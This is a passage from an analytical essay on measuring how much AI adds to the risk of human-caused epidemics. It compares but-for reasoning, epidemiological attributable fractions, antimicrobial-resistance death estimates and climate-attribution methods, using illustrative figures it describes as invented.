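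A chatbot and an older source of knowledge can replace each other, just as two AI models can. Suppose an attacker learns something from a chatbot but would otherwise have learned it from a search engine, a textbook or a colleague. Under the NESS test, the chatbot's answers are a cause of the attack, while the textbook, like the fire that arrived late, is not, because the attacker never opened it. Yet the attack would have gone ahead without the chatbot, so AI's but-for effect is zero. Even if investigators found a chatbot transcript behind every attack in a given year, that would not show that AI had increased the number of attacks.

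How much AI adds to the risk depends on who the attackers are. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without AI tools. A chatbot offers these people knowledge they already have. He is more worried about specialised biological tools that could advance the scientific frontier. The risk from those tools is harder to discount on the grounds that attackers could learn the same things elsewhere, since the discoveries would be new.

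Most substitutes for AI are imperfect, because a search takes longer than asking a chatbot and a colleague may wonder why someone wants to know. To see how to count a partial substitute, suppose that ten people a century make a serious attempt to cause an epidemic, and that each has a 4% chance of success using search engines, books and colleagues. That gives 0.4 epidemics a century. If chatbots raise the chance to 5%, the figure becomes 0.5, so their but-for effect is 0.1 epidemics a century. Comparing chatbot users with people who had no help at all, and only a 1% chance, would overstate this effect as 0.4.

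AI can also change how many people try, as Batalis warned. If twelve people a century tried instead of ten, the expected number of epidemics would rise to 0.6 and AI's effect would double. Uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI, cannot detect this half of the effect.

### Which world without AI?

The question of what replaces a removed cause also arises outside AI. Wright and Puppe mention a driver who was going ten miles an hour over the limit. If he hadn't been, one can ask how fast he would have been driving, or whether he would have been playing golf instead. Lawyers change only the condition at issue and leave everything else as it was. That works fairly well for a speeding car but less well for AI, which consists of thousands of programs that many organisations built over several decades. People who say "without AI" may therefore be removing quite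 different things.

The table below gives four possible reference worlds, again with invented figures. All four have today's biotechnology, and the present risk is taken to be 1.0%.

| Reference world | What is missing | Yearly risk there | AI's but-for effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine learning at all | Every program that learns from data | 0.3% | 0.7 points |
| AI frozen at a past date | Every model since that date | 0.6% | 0.4 points |
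| Present AI with working safeguards | Most of the dangerous help | 0.4% | 0.6 points |
| Next model withheld | One future model, which would raise the risk to 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.1 points |

The most natural reading of "without AI" is a world with no machine learning at all, which is also the hardest to say anything about. Search engines rely on machine learning too, so removing it also removes part of what an attacker would have used in place of a chatbot. Nobody can bring this world about, and it is mainly useful for studying history and making arguments.

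Freezing AI at a past date is easier to picture, because people remember what that AI could do. The choice of date matters, because a freeze just before the first popular chatbots would remove the chatbots but leave AlphaFold. Laboratories would have kept improving after the freeze, so the risk in this world would differ from the risk on the day of the freeze. Subtracting the risk in 2020 from today's risk, for example, would wrongly attribute to AI the effects of everything else that changed in between.

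The world with safeguards keeps the models but removes most of their dangerous answers. Courts can make a similar comparison. When a tree fell on a speeding train, the train would have been elsewhere if the driver had not driven it, but a court can limit its question to the wrongful part of the conduct, the speeding. Some slower speeds and some faster ones would also have kept the train clear of the tree, so speeding as such was not necessary for the accident. Similarly, someone might blame an AI company for releasing a model without safeguards but not for building it, and would then compare the release with a release of the same model with safeguards.

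Withholding the next model is the only one of the four that a single company can choose, and it gives the smallest figure. The figure would be smaller still if a competitor were about to release something similar, as in Parfit's first rescue. Small figures can also mislead when there are many of them. If seven models in a row each added 0.1 points, each would look minor compared with the one before it, but together they would add the full 0.7.

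### Deaths from drug-resistant infections

Health researchers face the same problem of several reference worlds when they estimate deaths from antibiotic-resistant bacteria, a field with far more data. Their estimates differ by a factor of about four, depending on what they assume in place of the resistant infection.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with resistant infections, 20 die. Perhaps 15 of them would have died even if a standard drug had worked, because they were old, very ill or reached hospital late. Resistance therefore caused 5 deaths if the comparison is with a treatable infection, and 20 if it is with no infection. The real numbers show a similar gap.

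*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022), which covered 204 countries and territories, reported the smaller total as "attributable to" resistance and the larger one as "associated with" it. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) used the same two definitions for later years and for a forecast in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*.

| Year | Deaths compared with a treatable infection | Deaths compared with no infection | Ratio |
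|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.27 million | 4.95 million | 3.9 |
| 2021 | 1.14 million | 4.71 million | 4.1 |
| 2050 (forecast) | 1.91 million | 8.22 million | 4.3 |

Bacterial infections killed roughly 8.9 million people in 2019. Resistance was responsible for 14% or 56% of those deaths, depending on which total is used. Uncertainty in the data doesn't explain the difference, and better data wouldn't remove it. The estimates range from 0.9 to 1.7 million deaths for the smaller total and from 3.6 to 6.6 million for the larger one, and these ranges do not overlap.

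The 2019 researchers reported both totals because they did not know what would happen without resistance. Some of the resistant infections would become treatable and others might not occur at all, in unknown proportions. They also thought the two totals were useful for different kinds of intervention. A new antibiotic would make resistant infections treatable, so the smaller total is a natural upper limit on what it could achieve, whereas a vaccine or cleaner water can prevent the infection altogether.

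Naghavi and colleagues also estimated the effects of changes that governments could make. They forecast that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics would prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, and that new drugs against one large group of bacteria would prevent 11 million deaths from resistance. These forecasts are probably more useful to a health minister than either total.

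One could report AI's effect on biological risk in the same two ways. The risk attributable to AI would be how much more risk attackers pose with AI than with their next best source of help. The risk associated with AI would include every epidemic in which the attackers used AI. The two numbers would be very different, and the gap would probably widen with time. As people come to use AI for most of their work, attackers will too, and the share of risk associated with AI will climb towards 100% whether or not AI makes anyone more dangerous.

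### When AI and biotechnology change each other

Advances in AI and biotechnology speed each other up, so without AI, some of today's biotechnology would not exist yet, and neither would the risk it brings. In the four-world table, however, removing AI leaves biotechnology unchanged.

It is hard to say how much of the advance in biotechnology would be missing without AI. Halstead writes that AI tools already contribute to many areas of biomedicine. But he reports that the price of making genes fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016, before today's AI existed, so a good part of the advance did not depend on it.

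In epidemiology, a mediator is a factor through which a cause acts. Smoking, for example, may lead to a stroke partly by widening the small veins, in which case the veins are the mediator. Smoking may also do more damage in people whose veins are already wide, which is an interaction. According to *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, researchers who examine mediation and interaction separately get inaccurate results when one factor plays both roles. In 2014 VanderWeele proposed handling them together by dividing the total effect of a cause into four parts.

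Here AI is the cause and the biotechnology advance is the mediator. We write q for the probability that the advance would have happened by now without AI, and we assume that it was certain with AI. The four risks keep their earlier symbols (p10, for example, is the risk with AI only), and I is the interaction, 0.6 percentage points. The table shows AI's effect in percentage points for three values of q.

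| Part of AI's effect | Formula | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect: what AI adds if the biotechnology advance never happens | p10 − p00 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reference interaction: what AI adds by combining with biotechnology that would have come anyway | I × q | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mediated interaction: what AI adds by combining with biotechnology that it brought about itself | I × (1 − q) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
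| Pure indirect effect: what the biotechnology that AI brought about adds without any further help from AI | (p01 − p00) × (1 − q) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The middle column assumes an even chance that the biotechnology advance would have happened without AI. The risk without AI is then the average of 0.3% and 0.1%, or 0.2%. The risk with AI is 1.0%, so AI adds 0.8 percentage points. If the advance would certainly have happened anyway, AI adds 0.7 points, as in the simple but-for test. If the advance depended entirely on AI, AI accounts for the whole rise of 0.9 points.

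The two parts that pass through biotechnology concern different people. Suppose AI makes some piece of laboratory equipment much cheaper. If the equipment is dangerous only when people also have AI to guide them, the extra risk is mediated interaction. If a trained person can misuse it without AI, the extra risk belongs to the pure indirect effect. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, complain that statisticians often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance, although it can be informative. For AI, it matters to the choice of safeguards, because restricting access to dangerous models would prevent the mediated interaction but not the pure indirect effect. The cheaper equipment would already be on sale.

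One can also group the parts in pairs, as *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* describes. The controlled direct effect and the reference interaction make up the natural direct effect, and the other two parts make up the natural indirect effect. With q at 0.5, each pair adds up to 0.4 points, so half of AI's effect would run through biotechnology.

The method still requires choosing a reference world. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes the reference level of the mediator as arbitrary. The table above uses a world without the biotechnology advance. If the reference level were a world with the advance, and q were still 0.5, the controlled direct effect would be 0.7 points and the reference interaction would be minus 0.3. The total would still be 0.8, but anyone quoting only the direct effect could report either 0.1 or 0.7.

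A harder problem is that the decomposition includes AI's effect on biotechnology but not biotechnology's effect on AI. Reversing the roles gives a second answer. If there had been an even chance of today's AI without the biotechnology advance, removing that advance would lower the risk from 1.0% to 0.15%. AI would account for 80% of today's risk and biotechnology for 85%. To follow the influence in both directions, researchers would have to trace how each year's AI affected the next year's laboratories and how those laboratories affected later AI. Nobody has the data to do that with any precision.

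### What AI prevents

AI also lowers biological risk in some ways. Halstead notes that biological tools already contribute to vaccine development, and AI may help health agencies notice an outbreak while it is still small. The actual risk already reflects these benefits, so AI's but-for effect is the harm it does minus the harm it prevents.

Suppose AI's help with vaccines and detection stops a fifth of all outbreaks before they reach the stated death toll. If the present risk of 1.0% includes that protection, the risk without the protection would be 1.25%. The risk in a world without AI is 0.3%, so AI's gross effect, counting only the harm, is 0.95 points, and its net effect is 0.7 points. Safeguards that blocked every dangerous use and kept all the protection would lower the risk to 0.24%, which is less than in the world without AI. Getting rid of AI would therefore be a worse policy than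 making it safe, even if both were possible.

AI could lower the risk overall. If misuse of AI multiplies the risk by h, and AI's protection stops a fraction v of outbreaks, then AI lowers the risk whenever h × (1 − v) is less than 1. If AI raised the risk by a fifth and stopped a fifth of outbreaks, the product would be 0.96, so the risk would be 4% lower with AI. If misuse raised the risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, as in the example above, AI would have to stop more than 76% of outbreaks to offset the increase. Timing also matters, because an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a vaccine has to go through trials and production.

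Even if AI made the world safer overall, someone might cause an epidemic that would not have happened without AI. AI would count as a cause of that epidemic under the but-for test, while the epidemics AI had prevented would leave no evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts do not treat an act as the cause of a harm if the act made that kind of harm less likely, even when the particular harm would not have happened without it. The public might well blame AI anyway.

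Vaccines designed with AI would also protect people against natural epidemics, which don't count toward biological risk. If AI raised the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic by 0.1 percentage points and lowered the risk of a natural one by 0.2, it would increase biological risk even though fewer people would die in epidemics.

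## What do the attributable fractions of epidemiology measure?

AI's but-for effect is measured in percentage points, but people usually ask for a share of the risk. Epidemiologists get a share by dividing the but-for effect by the whole risk, and they call it the attributable fraction. Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, traces it to Levin's 1953 work on smoking and lung cancer. It is now a standard tool. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), an edition of the Global Burden of Disease, covers 676 pairs of a risk factor and a health outcome.

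### Two formulas

Both of the usual formulas start from the risk ratio, RR, which is people's risk with an exposure divided by the risk the same people would have without it. The attributable fraction among the exposed is

(RR − 1) / RR

If smoking multiplies smokers' risk of lung cancer by ten, the attributable fraction among smokers is 90%, so nine in ten of their cases would not have occurred without smoking.

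Levin's formula covers a whole population, in which only a proportion p has the exposure:

p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

If r is the risk of people without the exposure, people with it have a risk of r × RR, and the average risk is r(1 + p(RR − 1)). If nobody had the exposure, the average would be r. Levin's fraction is the difference between these two averages, divided by the first.

In the four-world table, AI raises the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.0% when the biotechnology advance is present, so the risk ratio is 3.33 and the attributable fraction is 70%. Levin's formula applies to a population of people, but the table only compares worlds. To use the formula, suppose that the risk is 1.0% if every would-be attacker uses AI and 0.3% if none does, and that users and non-users are otherwise alike. If a fifth of would-be attackers use AI, the risk is 0.44%, and 0.14 percentage points of that,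 or 32%, would be absent without AI.

| Would-be attackers who use AI | Yearly risk | AI's attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44% | 32% |
| 50% | 0.65% | 54% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 65% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 70% |

AI is equally capable in every row, so its fraction can more than double just because more people use it. A specialised design tool that multiplied the risk by ten, but that only 1% of attackers used, would have a fraction of about 8%, while a chatbot that raised the risk by 50% and that all attackers used would have a fraction of 33%. For this reason, Benichou warns that attributable fractions seldom carry over from one population to another.

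Levin's formula uses the exposed share of the population, which is easy to confuse with the exposed share of the cases. In the first row, the fifth of attackers who use AI cause 0.20 of the 0.44 points of risk, so 45% of epidemics involve AI. An investigator who set p to 45% rather than 20% would get a fraction of 51% instead of 32%. Benichou gives a second formula that multiplies the exposed share of the cases by the attributable fraction among the exposed. Here that is 45% of 70%, or 32%.

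Both formulas compare the actual world with one in which nobody has the exposure. Benichou also describes the generalised impact fraction, which compares the actual world with one in which fewer people have the exposure. If safeguards cut the proportion of attackers with useful AI help from 100% to 20%, the risk would fall from 1.0% to 0.44%, so the impact fraction would be 56%. That is probably closer to what a regulator could achieve than the 70% reduction from eliminating useful AI help entirely.

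### Sums above 100%

With AI in place, the biotechnology advance has a risk ratio of 5 and an attributable fraction of 80%, so the total is again 150%. Epidemiologists routinely find totals above 100%. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) reports fractions for separate risk factors that total almost 270% for ischaemic heart disease and 133% for lung cancer.

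Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* mentions a debate over whether the fractions in a single model may add up to more than 100%, and lists Rowe, Powell and Flanders (2004) among those who accept totals above 100%. They argue, as Rothman's model already implies, that several factors can contribute to the same case. Each fraction also describes a different hypothetical world. In *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019*, the researchers set each risk factor in turn to its safest level and leave all the others as they are. The Global Burden of Disease therefore assigns each death to one disease but lets risk factors overlap.

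An example that Benichou takes from Begg shows how large the overlap can be. Each of two exposures multiplies a person's risk by nine, and together they multiply it by 81. The population is split evenly among people with both exposures, only the first, only the second, and neither. The average risk is 25%. Removing either exposure alone would lower it to 5%, so each has an attributable fraction of 80%. Removing both would lower it to 1%, so the joint fraction is 96%, although the two separate fractions add up to 160%.

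Benichou reports Walter's result that separate fractions add up to the joint one only if nobody has both exposures or if the exposures' effects on risk add. For AI and biotechnology, the first condition would mean that no attacker uses both, which is hard to imagine.

Because of this overlap, one factor's fraction does not limit another's to the remainder. Researchers once estimated that four established risk factors accounted for 41% of breast cancer, so other factors must account for at least 59%. But a newly discovered factor could account for more than 59%, because it might also be necessary for many of the cases in the 41%. Likewise, biotechnology's fraction is 80%, not 30%, even though AI's is 70%.

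### How to combine fractions

People who know only the separate fractions, a and b, often combine them with the formula

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

*Comparison of Methods Used to Estimate the Global Burden of Disease* uses two kinds of inadequate breastfeeding to illustrate the formula for combining attributable fractions. If one accounts for 20% of a health problem and the other for 10%, the formula gives 28% for the two together. Removing the first leaves 80% of the problem, and removing the second leaves 90% of that, which is 72%.

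The formula therefore assumes that removing the second cause leaves the same proportion of the risk whether or not the first is present. This is false in the four-world table, where removing the biotechnology advance leaves a fifth of the risk if AI is present (0.2% out of 1.0%) and a third if it is not (0.1% out of 0.3%). As a result, the formula gives a joint fraction of 94%, while the true one is 90%.

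The next table keeps the first three risks of the four-world table and varies the risk with both advances.

| Risk with both | AI's fraction | Biotechnology's fraction | Formula | True joint fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (effects add) | 25% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 0.6% (effects multiply) | 50% | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| 1.0% (four-world table) | 70% | 80% | 94% | 90% |

The formula is exact when the effects multiply. It understates the combined fraction when the joint effect is less than multiplicative and overstates it when the joint effect is more than multiplicative. In the top row, adding the separate fractions gives the combined fraction, as Walter's second condition implies.

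The two exposures also have to be statistically independent, meaning that people with one are no more likely than others to have the other. *Comparison of Methods* predicts that this condition will fail in most cases, making the formula's result too high. Suppose the effects of AI and biotechnology multiply, but half of would-be attackers use both and the other half use neither. The formula then gives 76%, while the true fraction is 71%.

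A third error arises when one cause acts through another. The Global Burden of Disease corrects for it with mediation factors, which reduce a risk factor's fraction by the part of its effect that passes through other factors. *Low- and middle-income countries demonstrate rapid growth of type 2 diabetes* gives the corrected formula, which replaces a with a × (1 − m), where m is the mediation factor. In the previous section's example with an even chance of the biotechnology advance without AI, AI's fraction is 80% and half of its effect runs through biotechnology. The joint fraction is 90%. The uncorrected formula gives 96% and the corrected one gives 88%, so the correction turns a 6-point overestimate into a 2-point underestimate.

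Someone who knows the risk with neither advance needs none of this. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* defines the joint fraction as the part of the risk that would be absent if all the factors were at their reference levels. Here that is (1.0 − 0.1) / 1.0, or 90%. For biological risk, though, the world with neither advance is the hardest of the four to assess, so forecasters may be tempted to use the formula anyway.

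### Excess cases and etiologic cases

So far, "attributable" has meant that the harm would not have occurred without the cause. It can also mean that the cause contributed to the harm. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, found both meanings in textbooks of the time, often without any distinction between them. They call a case that would not have occurred without the exposure an excess case, and any case to which the exposure contributed an etiologic case. Every excess case is etiologic, but not every etiologic case is an excess case.

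The main example is a group of former soldiers whom a nuclear test exposed to radiation. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, six of them in the last five years. Researchers know from a perfect comparison group that 18 cases would have occurred without the radiation. The excess fraction is therefore (24 − 18)/24, or 25%.

The etiologic fraction depends on how the radiation worked. Perhaps it brought every soldier's leukaemia forward by five years. Without it, the last six would have fallen ill after the 20 years were up, and the other 18 would have fallen ill within the 20 years, but later than they did. Radiation would then have contributed to all 24 cases, and the etiologic fraction would be 100%. Or perhaps it caused harmful mutations in six soldiers and did nothing to the rest, in which case the etiologic fraction is 25%. Both accounts predict 24 cases with radiation and 18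 without, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the biology, not a larger study.

The attack in the previous section, by someone who learned something from a chatbot but would otherwise have found it in a textbook, is an etiologic case for AI but not an excess case. If every attacker uses AI, the excess fraction in the four-world table is 70%, but the etiologic fraction could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. The remaining 0.3 points of risk come from people who would have succeeded without AI, and the table doesn't show how many of them AI helped. If AI helped half of them, the etiologic fraction is 85%.

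A doctor can't tell from examining a leukaemia whether radiation contributed to it, but someone investigating a biological attack might find the attacker's chatbot transcripts. For biological attacks, the etiologic fraction may therefore be easier to establish than the excess fraction, which would still require a judgement about what each attacker would have done without AI.

### How time changes the answer

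Greenland and Robins use rabies as an extreme example of how the etiologic and excess fractions can differ. Everyone born in 1860 who developed its nervous symptoms died of it, so the etiologic fraction of rabies for death among them is 100%. All of them would have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so the excess fraction over that period is zero.

Something similar happens to biological risk over long periods. The table below compares the probabilities of at least one epidemic in the period, assuming a yearly risk of 1.0% with AI and 0.3% without it.

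| Period | With AI | Without AI | AI's excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 0.3% | 70% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 3.0% | 69% |
| 100 years | 63% | 26% | 59% |
| 500 years | 99% | 78% | 22% |

The difference hardly matters over ten years, but over centuries the fraction falls towards zero, because an epidemic would almost certainly happen with or without AI. Someone who wants to know how AI changes the chance of ever having such an epidemic could therefore reasonably reach a much smaller figure than someone who works with yearly risk.

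AI might also speed attacks up without making more of them possible. Suppose it shortened every successful attempt by five years, and the same number of people started an attempt each year. The faster attacks would overlap with slower ones already under way, so for about five years there would be twice as many epidemics as before. After that, the yearly risk would return to its old level and AI's yearly excess fraction to zero, even though AI contributed to every epidemic. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins recommend measuring the time lost directly, for example in years of life. For epidemics, a five-year delay could matter a lot if vaccines and detection were improving in the meantime.

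### Does a "directly attributable" fraction avoid the overlap?

Fuchs and Berger (2004), in *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*, think the ordinary attributable fraction cannot measure what one factor causes, because the fractions for several factors can sum to more than 100%. They also object to averaging over the orders in which one could remove the factors, because the average may share out responsibility fairly but does not estimate any one factor's effect. Their alternative, the directly attributable fraction, is the share of the original risk that disappears when the factor of interest is removed after all the others. They call the rest of the ordinary fraction "confounded", because one could just as well attribute it to the other factors.

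They apply this to data on oral cancer, where the ordinary attributable fractions are 66.2% for alcohol, 72.1% for tobacco and 76.2% for both together. Alcohol's directly attributable fraction is 4.2%, the share of the original cases that ending alcohol use would remove if everyone had already stopped smoking. Tobacco's is 10%. About 62% of cases are confounded between the two.

In the four-world table, removing the biotechnology advance leaves a risk of 0.2%. Removing AI as well lowers the risk by another 0.1 percentage points, so AI's directly attributable fraction is 10%. Biotechnology's is 20%. Another 60% is confounded and still not assigned to either advance, and the last 10% is the risk that existed before both. The four figures add up to 100%, but the first three are the lines for AI alone, biotechnology alone and both together, divided by today's total risk.

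The names "directly attributable" and "confounded" are also misleading. AI's directly attributable fraction is its first-in effect, meaning its effect in a world without the biotechnology advance. This fraction falls to zero when both advances are strictly necessary, although removing AI would then prevent nine tenths of the risk. "Confounded" suggests that we don't know which factor raised the risk, but in this case we would know that neither could have raised it alone.

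The total can exceed 100% under this proposal too. If either advance alone were enough to raise the risk from 0.1% to 1.0%, removing one would not change the risk, and then removing the other would prevent 90% of it. Each advance would have a directly attributable fraction of 90%, for a total of 180%. The confounded fraction of each would be minus 90%, which has no sensible meaning.

The result also depends on which factors are included. Fuchs and Berger added an invented third factor to the oral cancer data, and tobacco's ordinary fraction dropped from 72.1% to zero. They accept that all such measures require the data to include every relevant variable. For biological risk, the factors could include the wish to do harm. Removing that wish first would leave only accidents, and AI's directly attributable fraction would shrink to cover only what AI adds to accidents.

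*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* presents a more recent method that assigns weights to classes of causal pies (Rothman's sufficient causes). The weights add up to 100% because they belong to combinations of causes. A combination that contains both AI and biotechnology would get one weight, and the method would provide no way to divide it between the two.

### What biological risk lacks

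An attributable fraction measures the share of disease that removing an exposure would prevent, but only under certain conditions. Benichou lists three: the estimate must be unbiased, the exposure must cause the disease rather than merely accompany it, and removing the exposure must leave other risk factors unchanged. The third condition fails if AI speeds up biotechnology. Researchers also have to define the exposure exactly, and they need a population of cases to study.

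Confounding, in its usual sense, distorts a comparison when people with the exposure differ from others in ways that also affect their risk. In a study of oral cancer that Benichou cites, the attributable fraction for smoking was 51.3% before adjustment and 30.6% after. People who ask AI about dangerous biology may be more determined than those who don't, and may be better or worse trained. Comparing the two groups would mix these differences with the effect of AI.

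Randomised trials avoid this problem. If the estimate of 1.4 from the trial by Hong and colleagues is treated as a risk ratio, it corresponds to an attributable fraction of 29% among the novices with access, and its interval corresponds to fractions from minus 35% to 62%. The trial therefore gives an unconfounded estimate relevant to biological risk, but the estimate is imprecise and covers only novices' laboratory tasks. Extrapolating from those tasks to epidemics requires judgement.

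A definition of the exposure is missing too, though someone could supply one. Even for air pollution, Plass and colleagues note, researchers must decide which particle sizes they mean. They also need a reference level. For smoking it is zero, but for blood pressure it is the healthiest level, a systolic pressure of about 120. For AI, as the previous section showed, both the exposure and the reference level could be several things. A definition such as "access to a chatbot without safeguards" would work, as long as nobody then quoted the result as the fraction for AI in general.

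The lack of cases is the most serious gap, because no definition can supply them. Nobody has data on a series of human-caused epidemics, some caused by people who used AI and others by people who did not, from which to estimate a risk ratio. Even with plentiful data, estimates can differ widely. Plass and colleagues describe a comparison of five published curves relating fine particles to mortality in the Nordic countries. With the same exposure and health data, the estimated deaths ranged from 1,800 to 18,000.

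Forecasters can put their own probabilities into the formulas instead, but the fraction is then only as reliable as their guess about the risk without AI. If they agree that today's risk is 1.0% but their estimates of the risk without AI range from 0.1% to 0.6%, AI's fraction ranges from 90% down to 40%.

Another option is to count smaller incidents, such as failed attempts, which are presumably more common. But AI's effect depends on what else attackers have, just as the effect of asbestos depends on smoking. In the four-world table, AI's attributable fraction is 50% without the biotechnology advance and 70% with it, so an estimate based on incidents involving poorly equipped people could be too low for people with the latest equipment.

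## How do climate scientists attribute a single heatwave?

Climate scientists also lack a series of cases to compare, because there is only one Earth and it has already warmed. Instead, they simulate the climate with and without human influence and compare the results. They now do this routinely after heatwaves, floods and droughts. *Attribution of Extreme Events to Climate Change* (Otto, 2023) puts the number of such studies at more than 500.

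The method is about twenty years old. In January 2003, with the Thames about 30 centimetres from his kitchen door, the climate scientist Myles Allen heard on the radio that nobody could attribute the floods in southern England to past emissions. He wrote a commentary asking whether such attribution would always be impossible or was only impossible at the time, according to Tandon's *Q&A* for Carbon Brief (2024).

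### Two simulated worlds

Scientists first define the event. A heatwave has no natural boundaries, so they choose a region, a period and a threshold, such as an average summer temperature. They then simulate the climate many times with the actual human influence and many times without it, keeping natural influences such as volcanoes and changes in the sun in both sets. They need many runs because weather is chaotic, so each run produces different summers.

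Next, they count how often the simulated summers exceed the threshold. The probability with human influence is p1 and the probability without it is p0. Finally, they calculate the fraction of attributable risk:

1 − p0/p1

If 8 summers in 1,000 exceed the threshold with human influence and 2 in 1,000 do so without it, the fraction of the risk attributable to human influence is (8 − 2)/8, or 75%. Climate scientists borrowed this formula from epidemiology, where it gives the attributable fraction among the exposed.

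Research teams can typically run only 10 to 100 simulations of each world, according to *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015). That is too few to estimate the probability of a once-in-several-centuries event by counting. Scientists can instead fit a curve to the hottest simulated summers and use it to estimate the probability of even hotter ones. They also have to check that their models can reproduce the kind of event they are studying. Otto notes that a team may abandon a study if no model is good enough.

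### The summer of 2003

In 2003 central and western Europe had their hottest summer on record, and the heat killed an estimated 20,000 people. Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) published the first formal attribution study of a single heatwave, *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*. They used average summer temperatures across a large part of continental Europe and set the threshold at 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average. Only the summer of 2003 had exceeded it since records began in 1851.

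Their average estimate of the fraction was 75%, which means that human influence had made such a summer four times as likely. Their main, more cautious conclusion was that human influence had at least doubled the risk (a fraction of at least 50%), and they were more than 90% confident in this.

According to the IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, the three scientists' estimate assumed that human influence had raised average temperatures without making summers more variable. There was some evidence that European summers had also become more variable, which could make extreme heat even more likely. Stott later revisited the estimate with two colleagues and several newer models. According to *Dramatically increasing chance of extremely hot summers since the 2003 European heatwave* (2014), a summer as hot as 2003 had gone from happening once in thousands of years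 in the late twentieth century to once in a hundred years little more than a decade later.

The 2007 IPCC report also held that scientists could not attribute individual extreme events to outside influences, although they might attribute a change in their probability. On that view, the 75% describes summers like 2003, and nobody could say whether human influence caused the 2003 heatwave itself.

### Necessary but not sufficient

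Hannart and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, disagree. They argue that the fraction can be the probability that human influence caused the heatwave, depending on what "caused" means. A necessary cause is one without which the event would not have happened. A sufficient cause always brings the event about, although the event may also happen without it.

Hannart and Naveau, in *Probabilities of Causation of Climate Changes*, use light switches to explain the difference between necessary and sufficient causes. If a bulb lights only when both of its switches are on, each switch is necessary but not sufficient. If either switch can light the bulb alone, each is sufficient but not necessary. These two cases match the extremes for AI and biotechnology, in which both advances are needed or either is enough.

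Both kinds of causation can also be uncertain. The probability of necessity is the probability that an event would not have happened without the cause, given that both the cause and the event did occur. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that the event would have happened with the cause, given that neither occurred. Under two assumptions, they are:

Probability of necessity = 1 − p0/p1

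Probability of sufficiency = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

To illustrate, Hannart and colleagues suppose that a summer like 2003 happens once in 1,250 years without human influence and once in 125 years with it. That gives p0 = 0.08% and p1 = 0.8%. They picked these figures from within wide ranges, which is one reason their answer differs from the 75% of the original study. One can think of a million possible summers, sorted by what would happen in each:

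| Kind of summer | Number per million |
|---|---|
| Exceeds the threshold with or without human influence | 800 |
| Exceeds it only with human influence | 7,200 |
| Does not exceed it either way | 992,000 |

The summer of 2003 exceeded the threshold, so it is one of the 8,000 in the top two rows. In 7,200 of those, there would have been no heatwave without human influence, so the probability of necessity is 90%. The probability of sufficiency is based on the 999,200 summers that have no heatwave in the world without human influence. Human influence would have caused a heatwave in 7,200 of them, so the probability of sufficiency is 0.72%.

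Human influence was therefore very probably necessary for the heatwave but almost certainly not sufficient, because the weather also had to be unusual that year. Hannart and colleagues point out that this is typical of rare events, which may have several necessary causes but seldom a sufficient one. They use the distinction to answer people who object that, since every weather event has many causes, nobody can say that emissions caused one. That objection requires a cause to be both necessary and sufficient, which would rule out most of what people ordinarily call causes. For example, someone who fires a gun in an apparently empty place and hits a person a kilometre away has caused the injury, even though such a shot would nearly always miss.

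The formulas assume that the cause is external, meaning roughly that nothing else affects both the cause and the event. This holds in climate simulations because the scientists set the emissions themselves. The formulas also assume that the cause never prevents the event. Suppose human influence prevented 100 of the 800 heatwaves that would have happened without it. Then only 700 of the 8,000 heatwaves with human influence would have happened anyway, and the probability of necessity would be 91% instead of 90%. Without this second assumption, the formula for necessity gives only a minimum.

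### How the definition of the event changes the answer

If the threshold is very low, both probabilities are very different. Hannart and colleagues consider the fact that the summer of 2003 was not unusually cold. Human influence was almost certainly sufficient for that, because it makes cold summers even rarer. But it was almost certainly not necessary, because most summers would not have been unusually cold without it.

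The length of the period matters too, as it did for AI's excess fraction. The table below uses the same yearly probabilities as before, but the event is now at least one such heatwave in the period.

| Period | Probability without human influence | Probability with it | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.08% | 0.8% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 200 years | 15% | 80% | 81% | 76% |
| 1,000 years | 55% | almost 100% | 45% | 99.9% |

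Over a single year, human influence is necessary but not sufficient. Over 200 years, roughly the industrial period, it is probably both, and over 1,000 years it is sufficient but no longer clearly necessary. The figures for longer periods are based on the unrealistic assumption that human influence was as strong throughout as it was in 2003. Hannart and colleagues expect that a more realistic calculation for the industrial period would lower the probability of necessity slightly and the probability of sufficiency perhaps a lot.

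Someone who asks whether emissions caused the 2003 heatwave could reasonably mean any of these events. An insurer whose contract covers one year would need the top row, while a government planning its defences has no particular interest in 2003.

### Russia, 2010

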